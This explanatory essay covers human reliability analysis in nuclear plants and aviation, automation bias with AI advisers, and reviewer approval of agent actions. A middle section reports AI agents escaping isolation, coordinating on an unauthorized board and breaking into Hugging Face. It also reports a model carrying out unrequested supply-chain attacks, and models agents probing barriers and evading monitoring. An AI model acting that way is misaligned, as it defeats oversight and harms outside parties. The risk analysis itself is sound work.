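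MDTA, a Korean method, takes some of its contexts from the physics of the plant. In its example, about two-thirds of small leaks leave the water far enough below boiling to look like a different accident. If the crew also misreads a rule about pressure in the containment building (probability 0.006), it diagnoses a steam leak. This path and a less likely one give a total misdiagnosis probability of 0.0064. The method treats it as certain that the crew then stops the injection, and multiplies by 0.2 and 0.1, the probabilities of missing two chances to recover. The structure is more convincing than THERP's, but the 0.006 still comes from THERP-like values or expert judgment.

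### The contexts nobody thought of

ATHEANA's sum covers only the contexts that the analyst found. In one example, a crew wrongly cuts the flow of water to the steam generators after a loss of main feedwater. The context combines a concern about cooling the reactor too fast (probability 0.1) with the failure of several level gauges (0.000001), and half of crews would then make the error, so its estimated probability is 0.00000005. As Reer points out, this implies that the error is negligible in 99.99999 percent of cases. Yet operators at two American plants, Trojan and Davis-Besse, had degraded this cooling in real events while their gauges were available. If crews made the error in only one ordinary case in 10,000, the estimate would be 2,000 times too low.

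MERMOS, a method from the French utility EDF, adds a remainder of 0.00003 to 0.0003 for failures that the analysts could not imagine. The remainder comes from expert judgment, but even its lower end is 600 times the ATHEANA result for the feedwater error. MERMOS analysts also write down the crew's reasons. In one of their scenarios, a crew stops the injection without being careless, because it believes that the reactor has enough water, sees pressure rising in the containment building, and wants to reduce the leak.

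Early versions of ATHEANA were unclear about what the analyst was searching for. In 1999 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reactor safeguards advisers noted that the draft defined an error-forcing context as one where error is likely, but elsewhere allowed contexts that didn't raise the probability of error. The simulator experiments revealed little about the search because, as Forester and colleagues point out, the researchers had largely chosen the contexts in advance.

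### CESA, and why PRAs still omit these errors

The Commission Errors Search and Assessment method (CESA), from Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute, starts with the action instead of the accident. *Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) describes four steps, in which the analyst lists the actions that procedures require after plant events, picks out those that could disable an important system, looks for scenarios in which such an action would wrongly appear to be required, and then studies and quantifies those scenarios. For example, "stop injection" is on the list because crews need it after a tube rupture. The analyst then looks for a leak that resembles one where stopping injection is correct.

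This makes the search finite. In *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study*, Reer, Dang and Hirschberg (2004) found plausible situations at a Swiss plant and quantified four of them. One was starting a reactor coolant pump whose cooling had degraded, which could damage its seals and cause a leak. The estimated probability was 0.012, because the procedure could mislead the crew and running the pump would serve another goal, preventing a steam bubble. CESA will miss an improvised action that no procedure requires, and its developers say it covers only some types of error.

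Errors of commission may add a lot to the estimated risk. *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor* (Podofillini, Dang and colleagues, 2013) found that the most important errors of commission at a Swiss reactor contributed about as much to risk as the most important omissions. The comparison is rough because the probabilities came from expert estimates, but it does not support the common practice of leaving out errors of commission.

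He and colleagues surveyed plants and technical organizations in 2017. Of the 17 that answered the question, four explicitly modeled errors of commission made after an accident had begun, along with their effects. Seven included these errors somewhere in their HEPs, though it wasn't clear that they modeled the effects, and six left them out. The respondents were not a representative sample. Many guidelines, including the American PRA standard, have no specific requirement for these errors, while the British regulator expects a systematic analysis of how operators could misdiagnose an accident.

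One reason for the omission is the amount of work involved. The search for contexts takes up dozens of pages in two of the ATHEANA examples. A wrong action can also change the course of the accident, so the analyst may have to redraw the event tree as well as add a number to it. Podofillini and Dang observe that inappropriate decisions often result from very specific combinations of factors, which makes it hard to reuse one plant's analysis at another. These are good reasons for delay, but leaving an error out of the model in effect assigns it a probability of zero.

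### Slips, mistakes and violations

The psychologist James Reason classified unsafe acts by what the person intended. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, as when the German operator pressed a neighboring button. A lapse is a forgotten step. In a mistake, the person does what they meant to do, but the plan is wrong, as at Three Mile Island. In a violation, the person knowingly departs from a safe practice.

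An error of commission can be a slip or a mistake. He et al. recommend concentrating on mistakes because people recover from them less easily. An operator who presses the wrong button will often notice that the plant has responded unexpectedly, but one who presses the intended button for a bad reason sees the expected response and has no cause to look further.

Most violations are not meant to cause harm. A technician may sign off a valve check without doing it because the last fifty checks found nothing. An analyst can treat this much like an ordinary error, since auditors can count such cases and their rate probably varies with workload and supervision. The technician doesn't want the valve to be in the wrong position and will help correct it if an alarm sounds. The plant loses the protection of that check, but its other defenses still work.

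### Germanwings flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flew it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. According to the French investigators' final report, he waited until the captain left the cockpit, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, and kept the door locked while the captain tried to get back in. On the previous flight that morning, he had briefly selected the same altitude while alone.

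Airlines had reinforced their cockpit doors after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The crew outside had an emergency code in case the pilots were incapacitated, but a switch in the cockpit could block the code, so that hijackers couldn't get in by forcing a crew member to enter it. On the Germanwings flight, these protections kept the captain from getting back into the cockpit to stop the co-pilot.

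Compare this with a pilot who falls ill, using invented numbers. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated on one flight in a million, the other pilot is out of the cockpit 5 percent of the time, and the door code fails one time in 100. If these are independent, the probability of all three is

0.000001 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000000005,

or one flight in two billion. Now suppose that on one flight in a million a pilot intends to crash, which is certainly far too high. That pilot can wait for the other to leave and then block the code, so the second and third factors are both close to 1. The probability is about one in a million, 2,000 times as high as for illness.

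An analyst could get the same answer by assigning complete dependence, but only after working out what the pilot would do. Asking whether two tasks share a crew or a location would not reveal that dependence. The value of a new safeguard is also harder to calculate when the act is deliberate. A third, independent barrier that fails one time in 100 cuts the risk from illness by a factor of 100. The same barrier might stop an attack by someone who knows about it, or it might only change the timing.

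Within days, European regulators recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. In 2016 they allowed airlines to relax this after assessing the risks. The rule removes the opportunity that this co-pilot used, but it gives another person regular access to the cockpit. The investigators also looked at incentives for reporting illness. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for the co-pilot, who didn't tell his employer. The system relied on pilots to report their own illness, although they could lose their license and income by doing so.

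### What replaces HRA when people mean harm

Swain and Guttmann's handbook excludes malevolent behavior. Nuclear plants handle it through security analysis, which usually doesn't estimate how often attacks will occur. Instead, regulators specify a threat that the plant must withstand, which can include an employee helping the attackers, and analysts assess whether the defenses would stop it.

Security analysts can reuse a PRA's fault trees to find what a saboteur could target. A minimal cut set of three valves may add very little to the risk estimated in a PRA because the chance that all three fail is one in a hundred million, but a saboteur could close all three deliberately. The analyst therefore ignores the failure probabilities, looks for places where one person could reach everything in a cut set, and protects those places. Plants also use background checks and drug tests to try to keep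 dangerous people out, and two-person rules to limit what any one employee can do alone.

These methods are weaker than HRA at its main strength, which is contributing to an estimate of a plant's total risk. They can show that a plant would resist a specified attack, but without a frequency for attacks, analysts can't add the result to the risk from pump failures and honest mistakes.

### When an AI agent breaks a rule

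The same categories can describe an AI agent's behavior without assuming that it has human motives. Correctly planning to edit one file but writing to another resembles a slip. Deleting a live database that the agent has misidentified as a test copy is closer to a mistake. An agent commits a violation when it does something its instructions forbid, even though its written reasoning or other behavior shows that it has registered the instruction.

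Testers can check the classification by rerunning the task with changes. If repeating the rule just before the critical step stops the forbidden action, forgetting or misreading was probably the cause. If the action persists when it helps complete the task but disappears when an equally easy permitted route is available, it looks more like a violation.

The classification can greatly change a reliability estimate. METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR doesn't consider either figure robust. A reliability analyst faces the same choice when a technician signs off a valve check without doing it and the valve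 happens to be in the right position.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One similarity to Germanwings is that the agents got around the safeguard meant to contain them. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If each agent had joined independently with 1 percent probability, about 12 would have taken part. An analyst would have been wrong to count the agents' isolation as a defense or to treat their decisions as independent.

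### Measured rates or responses to opportunity

On one view, testers can measure the rate of such acts as they would for any other failure. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation. With OpenAI's protective cyber filters switched off, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on, in 29.2 percent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs. These data are far better than anyone will ever have on pilots, and they make it reasonable to say that Astra was more prone to this act than Sol under those conditions.

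The opposing view is that a deliberate act depends on what the agent stands to gain and what it has access to, so a rate measured in one simulation is little help in predicting the rate in another setting. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack supports this view. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation would score them. If so, a different scoring system might have prevented the attack, and a general warning about good conduct might have had little effect.

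Even an agent with a constant tendency to break rules will have different failure rates in different jobs. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of exposing a forbidden shortcut, and the agent exploits one in 6.3 percent of the tasks where at least one appears. The probability of a violation is then (1 − 0.99¹⁰) × 0.063, or 0.6 percent, in a task with 10 steps, and 5.5 percent in a task with 200.

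The calculation changes again if the agent looks for ways past the barriers. Suppose five routes lead out of a restricted system and a barrier independently blocks each one 90 percent of the time. An agent that takes one route by accident gets out 10 percent of the time, while an agent that tries all five gets out 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Measuring how well the barriers stop accidental errors would therefore greatly overstate how well they stop an agent that is trying to get out.

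The second view is the better guide to prediction, but the measurements are still useful. Testers can use them to estimate the middle term of ATHEANA's sum, the probability of the unsafe act in a given context, and to see how that probability changes with a larger reward, weaker monitoring or an easier legitimate route. A model that recognizes the test may still behave differently in use. The measurements also apply to every copy of the model, whereas an airline that screens its pilots is looking for a rare individual.

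The first term, the probability of the context, needs different treatment. If an agent takes a forbidden action in 6.3 percent of unmonitored tasks, and monitoring is off at random in 1 percent of tasks, this context contributes 0.00063 to the sum. If the agent can turn monitoring off or postpone the action until it is off, the analyst should set that probability to 1, and the contribution is 0.063.

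## A nuclear control room with an AI adviser

Suppose a tube ruptures in one of a plant's steam generators and an AI system in the control room proposes a diagnosis. The crew checks it against the instrument readings and either accepts it or uses its own diagnosis. To include this in a probabilistic risk assessment, the analyst has to estimate how often the crew and the adviser together misidentify the accident or the damaged generator.

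Engineers are already designing such advisers. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a display for a commercial plant's control system. The display lists possible diagnoses with a confidence level for each, the readings that support them, any instruments that look faulty, and the time left before the reactor would shut down. The operators still choose which procedure to follow.

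### Four branches

The simplest model is a tree with two forks. The adviser is right or wrong, and the crew follows or overrides it. Here are two advisers with invented numbers:

| Adviser | Crew | Result | First adviser | Improved adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | Success | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 | 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702 |
| Right | Overrides | Failure | 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 | 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098 |
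| Wrong | Follows | Failure | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018 |
| Wrong | Overrides | Success | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 |
| | | Total failure | 0.0345 | 0.0278 |

The first adviser errs 5 percent of the time. Crews follow half of its errors and wrongly override 1 percent of its correct diagnoses, so the crew and adviser together fail about 3.5 percent of the time. The developers then reduce the adviser's error rate to 2 percent. Crews now seldom see it fail, and they follow 90 percent of the errors that remain. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. The joint failure rate falls only to about 2.8 percent, a 19 percent reduction, even though the adviser makes 60 percent fewer errors. If crews had still caught half of the errors, the joint rate would have fallen to 2.0 percent.

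With *e* as the adviser's error rate, *f* as the share of its errors that crews follow and *r* as the share of its correct diagnoses that they reject, the probability of failure is

*ef* + (1 − *e*)*r*.

The follow rate *f* is a form of dependence. If a crew working alone would misdiagnose 1 percent of ruptures, THERP's high dependence level gives the crew a 50.5 percent chance of misdiagnosis when the adviser is wrong. That is almost exactly the first adviser's follow rate. The improved adviser's follow rate of 90 percent lies between the high and complete levels.

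The value of either adviser depends on how well the crew would do alone. For a crew that misdiagnoses 1 percent of ruptures, both advisers make the plant less safe. In the complex tube rupture at Halden, where the radiation readings were missing, half the crews failed to identify and isolate the generator in time. Either adviser would have helped them a great deal if it had stayed accurate without those readings. That is doubtful, because Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably in scenarios outside their training data, perform poorly when instruments are faulty, and lose accuracy when moved from simulator data to a real plant.

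### What the tree assumes

The tree uses average rates, which can hide a connection between the adviser's errors and the crew's. Suppose 90 percent of ruptures are ordinary. In these the adviser errs 1 percent of the time, and crews follow only 20 percent of its errors because the radiation readings contradict it. In the other 10 percent the readings are missing, the adviser errs 41 percent of the time, and crews follow 80 percent of its errors. The adviser's average error rate is still 5 percent, but joint failure is

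0.9 × 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.044.

Suppose an analyst had measured the follow rate only in ordinary ruptures and found it to be 20 percent. Combining that with the average error rate of 5 percent would give 0.0195, less than half the true figure.

The tree also counts every rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a success, although the crew may replace it with another wrong one. If that happened in a fifth of such cases, the first adviser's total would rise from 0.0345 to 0.0395. Disputing the adviser's diagnosis takes time too, and a crew can run out of time even after reaching the right one. But the tree omits recovery, which would lower the total. Symptom-oriented procedures don't depend on a diagnosis, so they may help a crew recover after accepting a wrong one.

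A display like Cho and Lee's is also hard to represent with two forks. If the true diagnosis is second on the list with a confidence of 30 percent, it isn't clear whether the adviser was wrong, or whether a crew that chose that diagnosis was following the adviser or overriding it.

One wrong diagnosis can spoil everything the crew does after a tube rupture, which also complicates putting the result into a PRA. Suppose the analyst adds the first adviser's 0.025 to two HFEs separately and treats them as independent. The calculated chance that bad advice ruins both is then 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.0006, but the actual chance could be as high as 0.025. As with other shared causes, it would be better to enter "crew accepts a wrong diagnosis" as a single event. A failed sensor needs the same treatment, since it can mislead both the adviser and the crew.

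### Rating the adviser as a performance-shaping factor

An analyst might keep the existing methods and rate the adviser as one of the conditions under which the crew works. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest four places for it. The interface is the most natural, because SPAR-H's definition of that PSF already covers the adequacy of software.

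| Place | SPAR-H multiplier for diagnosis | Nearest PSF in IDHEAS-ECA | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | 0.5 if good, 50 if misleading | Human-system interface, or reliability of information | How often the adviser is wrong |
| Complexity | 0.1 if the diagnosis becomes obvious, 2 or 5 if checking the advice adds work | Task complexity | Whether the "obvious" diagnosis is true |
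| Training | 0.5 if high, 10 if low | Training | Trust that crews build up on the job |
| Teamwork | 0.8 if good, 2 if poor, under work processes | Team and organization factors | How far crews defer to a machine |

With the adviser under interface in SPAR-H, a rating of "good" gives a diagnosis HEP of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, and a rating of "misleading" gives 0.5. Neither describes an adviser that is right 95 percent of the time. The analyst has to split the cases first:

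0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 0.030.

This is close to the tree's 0.0345, but only because SPAR-H's value for a misleading interface happens to match the assumed follow rate. For the improved adviser, the same calculation gives 0.015, about half the tree's 0.028. SPAR-H has no way to raise the multiplier for misleading information when the information is generally more trustworthy.

Accounting for the adviser under complexity is more dangerous, because an analyst who decides that the adviser makes the diagnosis obvious can reduce the HEP to 0.001, even though the adviser's own error rate is 0.05, which is 50 times as high.

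IDHEAS-ECA lets the analyst describe the problem in more detail by asking whether the crew missed a reading that contradicted the adviser (a failure of detection), saw it but explained it away (understanding), or doubted the diagnosis and followed it anyway (decisionmaking). Its values still fit the case poorly, though. If wrong advice counts as a misleading key reading, the probability of a failure in understanding is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.016. This figure also doesn't account for the adviser's record. The NRC wrote the interteam coordination category for separate groups of people, such as a control room and a field crew, rather than for a dialogue with an AI.

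Skogstad and colleagues acknowledge that the values in existing methods were not set with AI in mind, and they would prefer new task types and PSFs. They mention teamwork as relevant if people come to see an AI system as more like a person than software, which they thought sounded like science fiction in 2024. It sounds less like science fiction in late 2026, but nobody has measured what multiplier such a teammate should have.

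### Do the old methods still apply?

Skogstad and colleagues have broader doubts about static HRA, which analyzes a fixed task under fixed conditions. An AI system that keeps learning will soon make the analysis out of date, and it also changes the operators' job. As the adviser improves, operators may check it less, lose skill and grow bored, until they are only formally part of the decision loop. If this happens, *f* rises toward 1 and *r* falls toward 0 in the tree, so the probability of failure approaches *e* and the crew no longer reduces the risk.

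An AI adviser also has indirect effects. A plant with a good adviser may employ fewer operators, and the profession may lose status, which Skogstad and colleagues say has happened to airline pilots. A static method would capture little of this. They suggest that AI may be a good reason to move to methods that simulate operators. But a simulated operator would still need a rule for when to believe the adviser, so changing methods doesn't supply the missing number.

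Andreas Bye of the Halden project is more comfortable with existing methods. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) argues that what matters for HRA is people's role in relation to the technology, whatever it is made of. Most modern methods start from the human, so analysts can still use them. He doubts that AI support will introduce failure modes that ordinary automation doesn't already have.

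The Halden experiments give him some support. All seven crews whose indicator falsely showed a relief valve as closed failed, and they would probably have failed whether a bad switch or a neural network had produced the false reading. But unlike an indicator, which reports one fact, an adviser offers a conclusion with reasons. A crew can check a suspicious indicator against other readings, but an adviser's wrong diagnosis may come with an explanation of those readings too.

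The two positions partly overlap. Skogstad and colleagues agree that a supervisory role fits many current uses of HRA, and a plant can avoid the problem they raise with continual learning by freezing the model between approved updates. Bye asks whether analysts should study the AI separately or treat it and the crew as one system. The tree suggests doing some of each, because analysts can measure the adviser's error rate on its own, but the follow rate depends on both the adviser and the crew, and no existing table contains it. Bye seems right that the structure of HRA still applies, but Skogstad and colleagues also seem right that its numbers don't.

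Bye also contrasts the 94 percent correct answers that AI developers talk about with the failure rates of around one in a million that nuclear process control needs. This is a little unfair as a standard for the adviser, because crews don't diagnose accidents that reliably either. THERP's curve puts their failure rate at one in 1,000 after 30 minutes. The stricter figure makes sense for a whole function with several layers of protection, and Bye's solution is to base the safety claim on conventional systems that work even if the AI fails.

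He suggests what he calls a wild idea, an adviser that deliberately mixes good and bad advice to keep operators alert. Suppose the adviser is wrong 20 percent of the time, and crews become so wary that they follow only 10 percent of its wrong diagnoses but also reject 5 percent of its correct ones. The joint failure probability would be 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 6 percent, which is worse than with either adviser in the table. The idea would suit training better than a real accident.

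### An early model of people and automation together

*The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (Wen, 2023) combines human errors and what it calls AI failures in one Bayesian network. Its example is a process-plant tank that separates gas from liquid and can explode if its pressure gets too high. The tank has four safeguards: the ordinary control system, an operator who responds to alarms, an automatic shutdown and a manual shutdown. Multiplying standard failure probabilities for the four gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. The network gives an accident probability between 0.0000076 and 0.00011, which is 76 to 1,100 times as high.

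Putting both kinds of failure in one model was a useful step, but the AI failure probabilities don't describe an adviser. Sensors and actuators each have a failure probability of 0.105 to 0.215, and the power supply has 0.075. Network faults, connection faults and insufficient storage all have 0.027 to 0.056. "Model uncertainty", the entry closest to a wrong diagnosis, has the same range as insufficient storage, so the range looks like a default rather than a finding. Wen mostly uses "AI" to mean conventional control, alarm and shutdown systems, and the analysis leaves out machine-learning controllers because industry was still trying them out.

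Other values are also hard to accept. In a sample table, noise alone gives a failure probability of 0.021 and heat alone gives 0.1, but the two together make failure certain. Raising the failure probabilities from their lower to their upper limits should make the plant need its last safeguard, manual shutdown, more often, but in Wen's results the probability of reaching it falls from about 0.29 to 0.13 percent. Wen says that some probabilities came from expert judgment and that the ranges are suitable only for comparisons.

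Three years later, researchers still lacked the AI part of such a model. Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, presented at the same July 2026 conference as Bye's paper, leaves defining AI failure modes and estimating their probabilities to future work.

### Experiments with operators

Experiments with computerized advice in control rooms go back more than forty years, with mixed results. In 1983, 28 reactor operators had to line up a piping system to cool a simulated reactor despite some failed components. *Response tree evaluation* reports that the experiment showed no improvement from a computer aid. In 1991 Halden tested DISKET, a Japanese diagnostic program that applied hand-written rules. According to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*, operators on a full simulator made better diagnoses with it.

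An aid can do harm by giving operators too little to do, if they just follow it, or too much, if they have to understand and check one more system. *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* studied this with a simulated nuclear plant and found that operators with the aid did better than a control group in at least some conditions.

These experiments mainly tested whether an aid helps. The tree must also cover what happens when the aid is wrong, and some of the clearest evidence comes from nursing. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged how likely patients were to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the AI was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100 percent, even if the data shown with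 the prediction didn't support it. These figures are changes in a performance score, so they can't be used as follow rates, and most of the participants were students. Still, they suggest that showing operators reasons and readings may not protect them from a bad diagnosis.

Licensed reactor crews are much scarcer. Idaho National Laboratory ran two studies of a prototype support system with three crews. Even if three crews each received one wrong diagnosis and all rejected it, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the rate at which crews follow wrong diagnoses would be 63 percent.

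Testing more crews wouldn't entirely solve the problem. To reproduce the trust that crews have in an adviser with a 2 percent error rate, experimenters would have to give them about 49 correct diagnoses for every wrong one, and few simulator programs have time for that. If a quarter of the diagnoses in the experiment are wrong, the crews will learn to be suspicious, and the measured follow rate will probably be lower than the rate in the real plant.

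*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using HRA to control the adviser itself, an AI agent that guides operators through procedures on digital displays. A computer model of the operator estimates mental workload, and a language model rates PSFs to produce an HEP based on IDHEAS-ECA. If the estimated risk is above a threshold, the system restricts what the agent can do and requires human approval. Xiao and colleagues report that the system constrained unsafe recommendations on a simulator while leaving the decision to the operator.

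The threshold is only as reliable as the human error probability (HEP) it is based on, and expert teams at Halden produced HEPs that differed by a factor of 100. The remedy is also odd, because the system asks the operator to judge its advice when the HEP is high, which is when the operator is likely to make a mistake.

### What regulators accept

Nuclear regulators in the United States and Britain think their existing rules can largely accommodate AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked its regulations and more than 500 guides, and in October 2024 found them generally sufficient, with some areas needing clarification. These areas include training and human factors, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The guides for safety-related software are adequate for AI but may need additions, and some other guides imply that only certified professionals can do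 certain jobs.

Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports an NRC official's view that verifying whether an AI system is explainable and interpretable is less straightforward than fitting AI under the rules. The agency was still deciding whether it needed a single guide for AI.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals instead of detailed rules, and plant operators must show that they have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes trial discussions with industry about two systems that interpret images. The participants found no fundamental conflict with existing regulation, though the report is not a formal regulatory position. Classifying an image of a weld is a much easier case than diagnosing an accident, because an inspector can recheck the image without the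 time pressure of a reactor losing water.

ONR cites research that has not found a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. It sees more promise in systems that combine AI with conventional technology. It wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and decision limits. It also expects safety cases to consider whether staff will lose skills, especially where a person makes the final decision.

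Adelard, the consultancy that did some of this research for ONR, published its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* in 2026. Adelard generally puts advisory systems in its low-risk group for autonomy, but warns that one could still pose a high risk if it misled operators during critical work. Some AI failures produce output that is plausible but wrong, so a plant can't assume that an operator will step in. A cautious analyst would set *f* close to 1 for those failures. Adelard leaves failure frequency out of its risk categories because it may be hard to determine for AI, but a PRA needs it.

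Regulators or their technical advisers from seven countries supported a similar exercise on software that looks for anomalies in live plant data. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, participants wanted AI systems to justify their outputs in a form that people can audit. They concluded that explanations alone are not enough where safety implications are high, and that plants still need several layers of protection.

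Requiring a certain accuracy from the adviser would not be enough either. Suppose a regulator allowed a plant to use an adviser only if joint failure stayed below 2 percent, and crews wrongly overrode 1 percent of its correct diagnoses. The adviser could be wrong up to 2.0 percent of the time if crews followed half of its errors, but only 1.1 percent of the time if they followed 90 percent. The developer could demonstrate the stricter figure with about 270 error-free test cases, provided they resembled real accidents. To find out which figure applied, the plant would have to give its own crews wrong advice and measure how often they followed it.

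## The Boeing 737 MAX and people who supervise automation and AI

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, crashed and killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused an automatic system to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots eventually lost control. Boeing's safety assessment had relied on pilots to correct such a fault within seconds, without a human error probability (HEP) for the conditions they would face. People who approve the actions of AI agents now have a similar job, and risk assessments that rely on them also need an HEP for the conditions they work in.

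### The assumption about pilots

The automatic system was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing added it because the 737 MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. MCAS took that angle from one of two sensors on the fuselage. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface on the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop it for good, the pilots had to cut power to the stabilizer motor with two other switches.

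*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists four assumptions behind Boeing's assessment of a false activation: pilots would readily recognize an unwanted stabilizer movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, and would follow procedures they had memorized. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) says that federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and described the condition as "catastrophic". According to CBS News, the data date back to 2012 and six internal reports noted the outcome, but Boeing didn't tell its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing has acknowledged that its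 assumptions about response time were wrong.

One slow pilot isn't enough to establish a failure rate, but pilots' response times vary, and a single figure doesn't show that. If the median were four seconds and the error factor were 3, about one pilot in twelve would take more than 10 seconds.

Boeing classified a false activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which might reduce control or add to the crew's workload but wouldn't destroy the aircraft. The classification determines how reliable the equipment has to be. As a rule, certification guidance tolerates a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If MCAS misfired as often as a major hazard may, and an uncorrected misfire destroyed the aircraft, the pilots' HEP could be no higher than

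0.000000001 / 0.00001 = 0.0001.

THERP's diagnosis curve gives a control-room team a failure probability of one in 10,000 after an hour, and no credit for a diagnosis in the first minute. The curve isn't a fair estimate for pilots, because they rehearse their response to a runaway stabilizer. Still, one failure in 10,000 is a lot to expect of them within seconds, and Boeing's assessment took their response for granted.

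### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested the hazard by moving the stabilizer in a simulator at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the controls get heavier. Boeing didn't simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. On the real flights, the false sensor reading that triggered MCAS also set off warnings that didn't indicate a stabilizer problem. The stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

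Boeing told the NTSB that it had wanted to study the pilots' response regardless of the cause. But the cause determines what else the pilots see and hear, so in ATHEANA's terms, Boeing tested the response outside its error-forcing context.

Three crews are known to have faced the real combination. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, according to the House Transportation Committee. The next day's crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements before the last few overcame them. A crew with an independent 1 percent chance of failing at each correction would have an 18 percent chance of failing at least once in 20. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft was still badly out of trim. Flight data suggest the power was back on shortly before MCAS activated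 for the last time.

These flights can't provide an unbiased estimate of the human error probability (HEP), because investigators looked at them after a crash. But if the true HEP were 0.01, the chance that at least two of three independent crews would fail would be about 3 in 10,000.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. It noted that Boeing's assumptions about pilots were consistent with FAA guidance, so other aircraft might have the same weakness. It made seven recommendations, including that the FAA require manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry had reported that no methods were available to evaluate the probability of human error for a particular design, although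 nuclear analysts had been using the THERP handbook for almost twenty years.

An HRA of MCAS could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten or more, judging by the simulator studies of reactor crews. But even an HEP of 0.01 would have been 100 times higher than the "major" classification allowed. A competent analyst would also have asked what the pilots would see if the sensor failed, which was probably more useful than the HEP itself.

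### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. In a risk model, the human failure event (HFE) is "reviewer approves a harmful action". This is a failure of recovery, because the agent has already chosen the wrong action and the reviewer is there to catch it. The reviewer may have only the text of the request, and nearly every request is harmless, whereas a control-room crew with an AI adviser has its own readings and a problem to solve.

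At least six conditions should affect the reviewer's human error probability (HEP): how rare harmful requests are, how many requests arrive, how long the reviewer spends on each, how visible the evidence of harm is, how much the reviewer trusts the agent, and whether the reviewer is losing the skill to do the work unaided.

Take a SPAR-H estimate for a programmer reviewing commands. Judging a command counts as diagnosis, with a nominal HEP of 0.01. The harm depends on which files the command would reach, so complexity is moderate (2). The screen shows the command but not its effects, so the interface is poor (10). With everything else nominal, the HEP is

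0.01 × 2 × 10 = 0.2.

Clicking the wrong button adds only 0.001 to the error probability. If the programmer is also tired, fitness for duty is degraded (a multiplier of 5), and SPAR-H's correction for three negative performance shaping factors gives an error probability of 0.50.

| Condition | Nearest PSF in SPAR-H | What the PSF leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of harm | None | The HEP is the same whether half the requests are harmful or one in 10,000 |
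| Number of requests | Fitness for duty | Habits that form in a reviewer who isn't tired |
| Time per request | Available time | A reviewer who has the time and doesn't use it |
| Visibility of evidence | Interface | Little |
| Trust in the agent | None | The effect of a long run of good requests |
| Loss of skill | Experience and training | Gradual decline in someone with years of experience |

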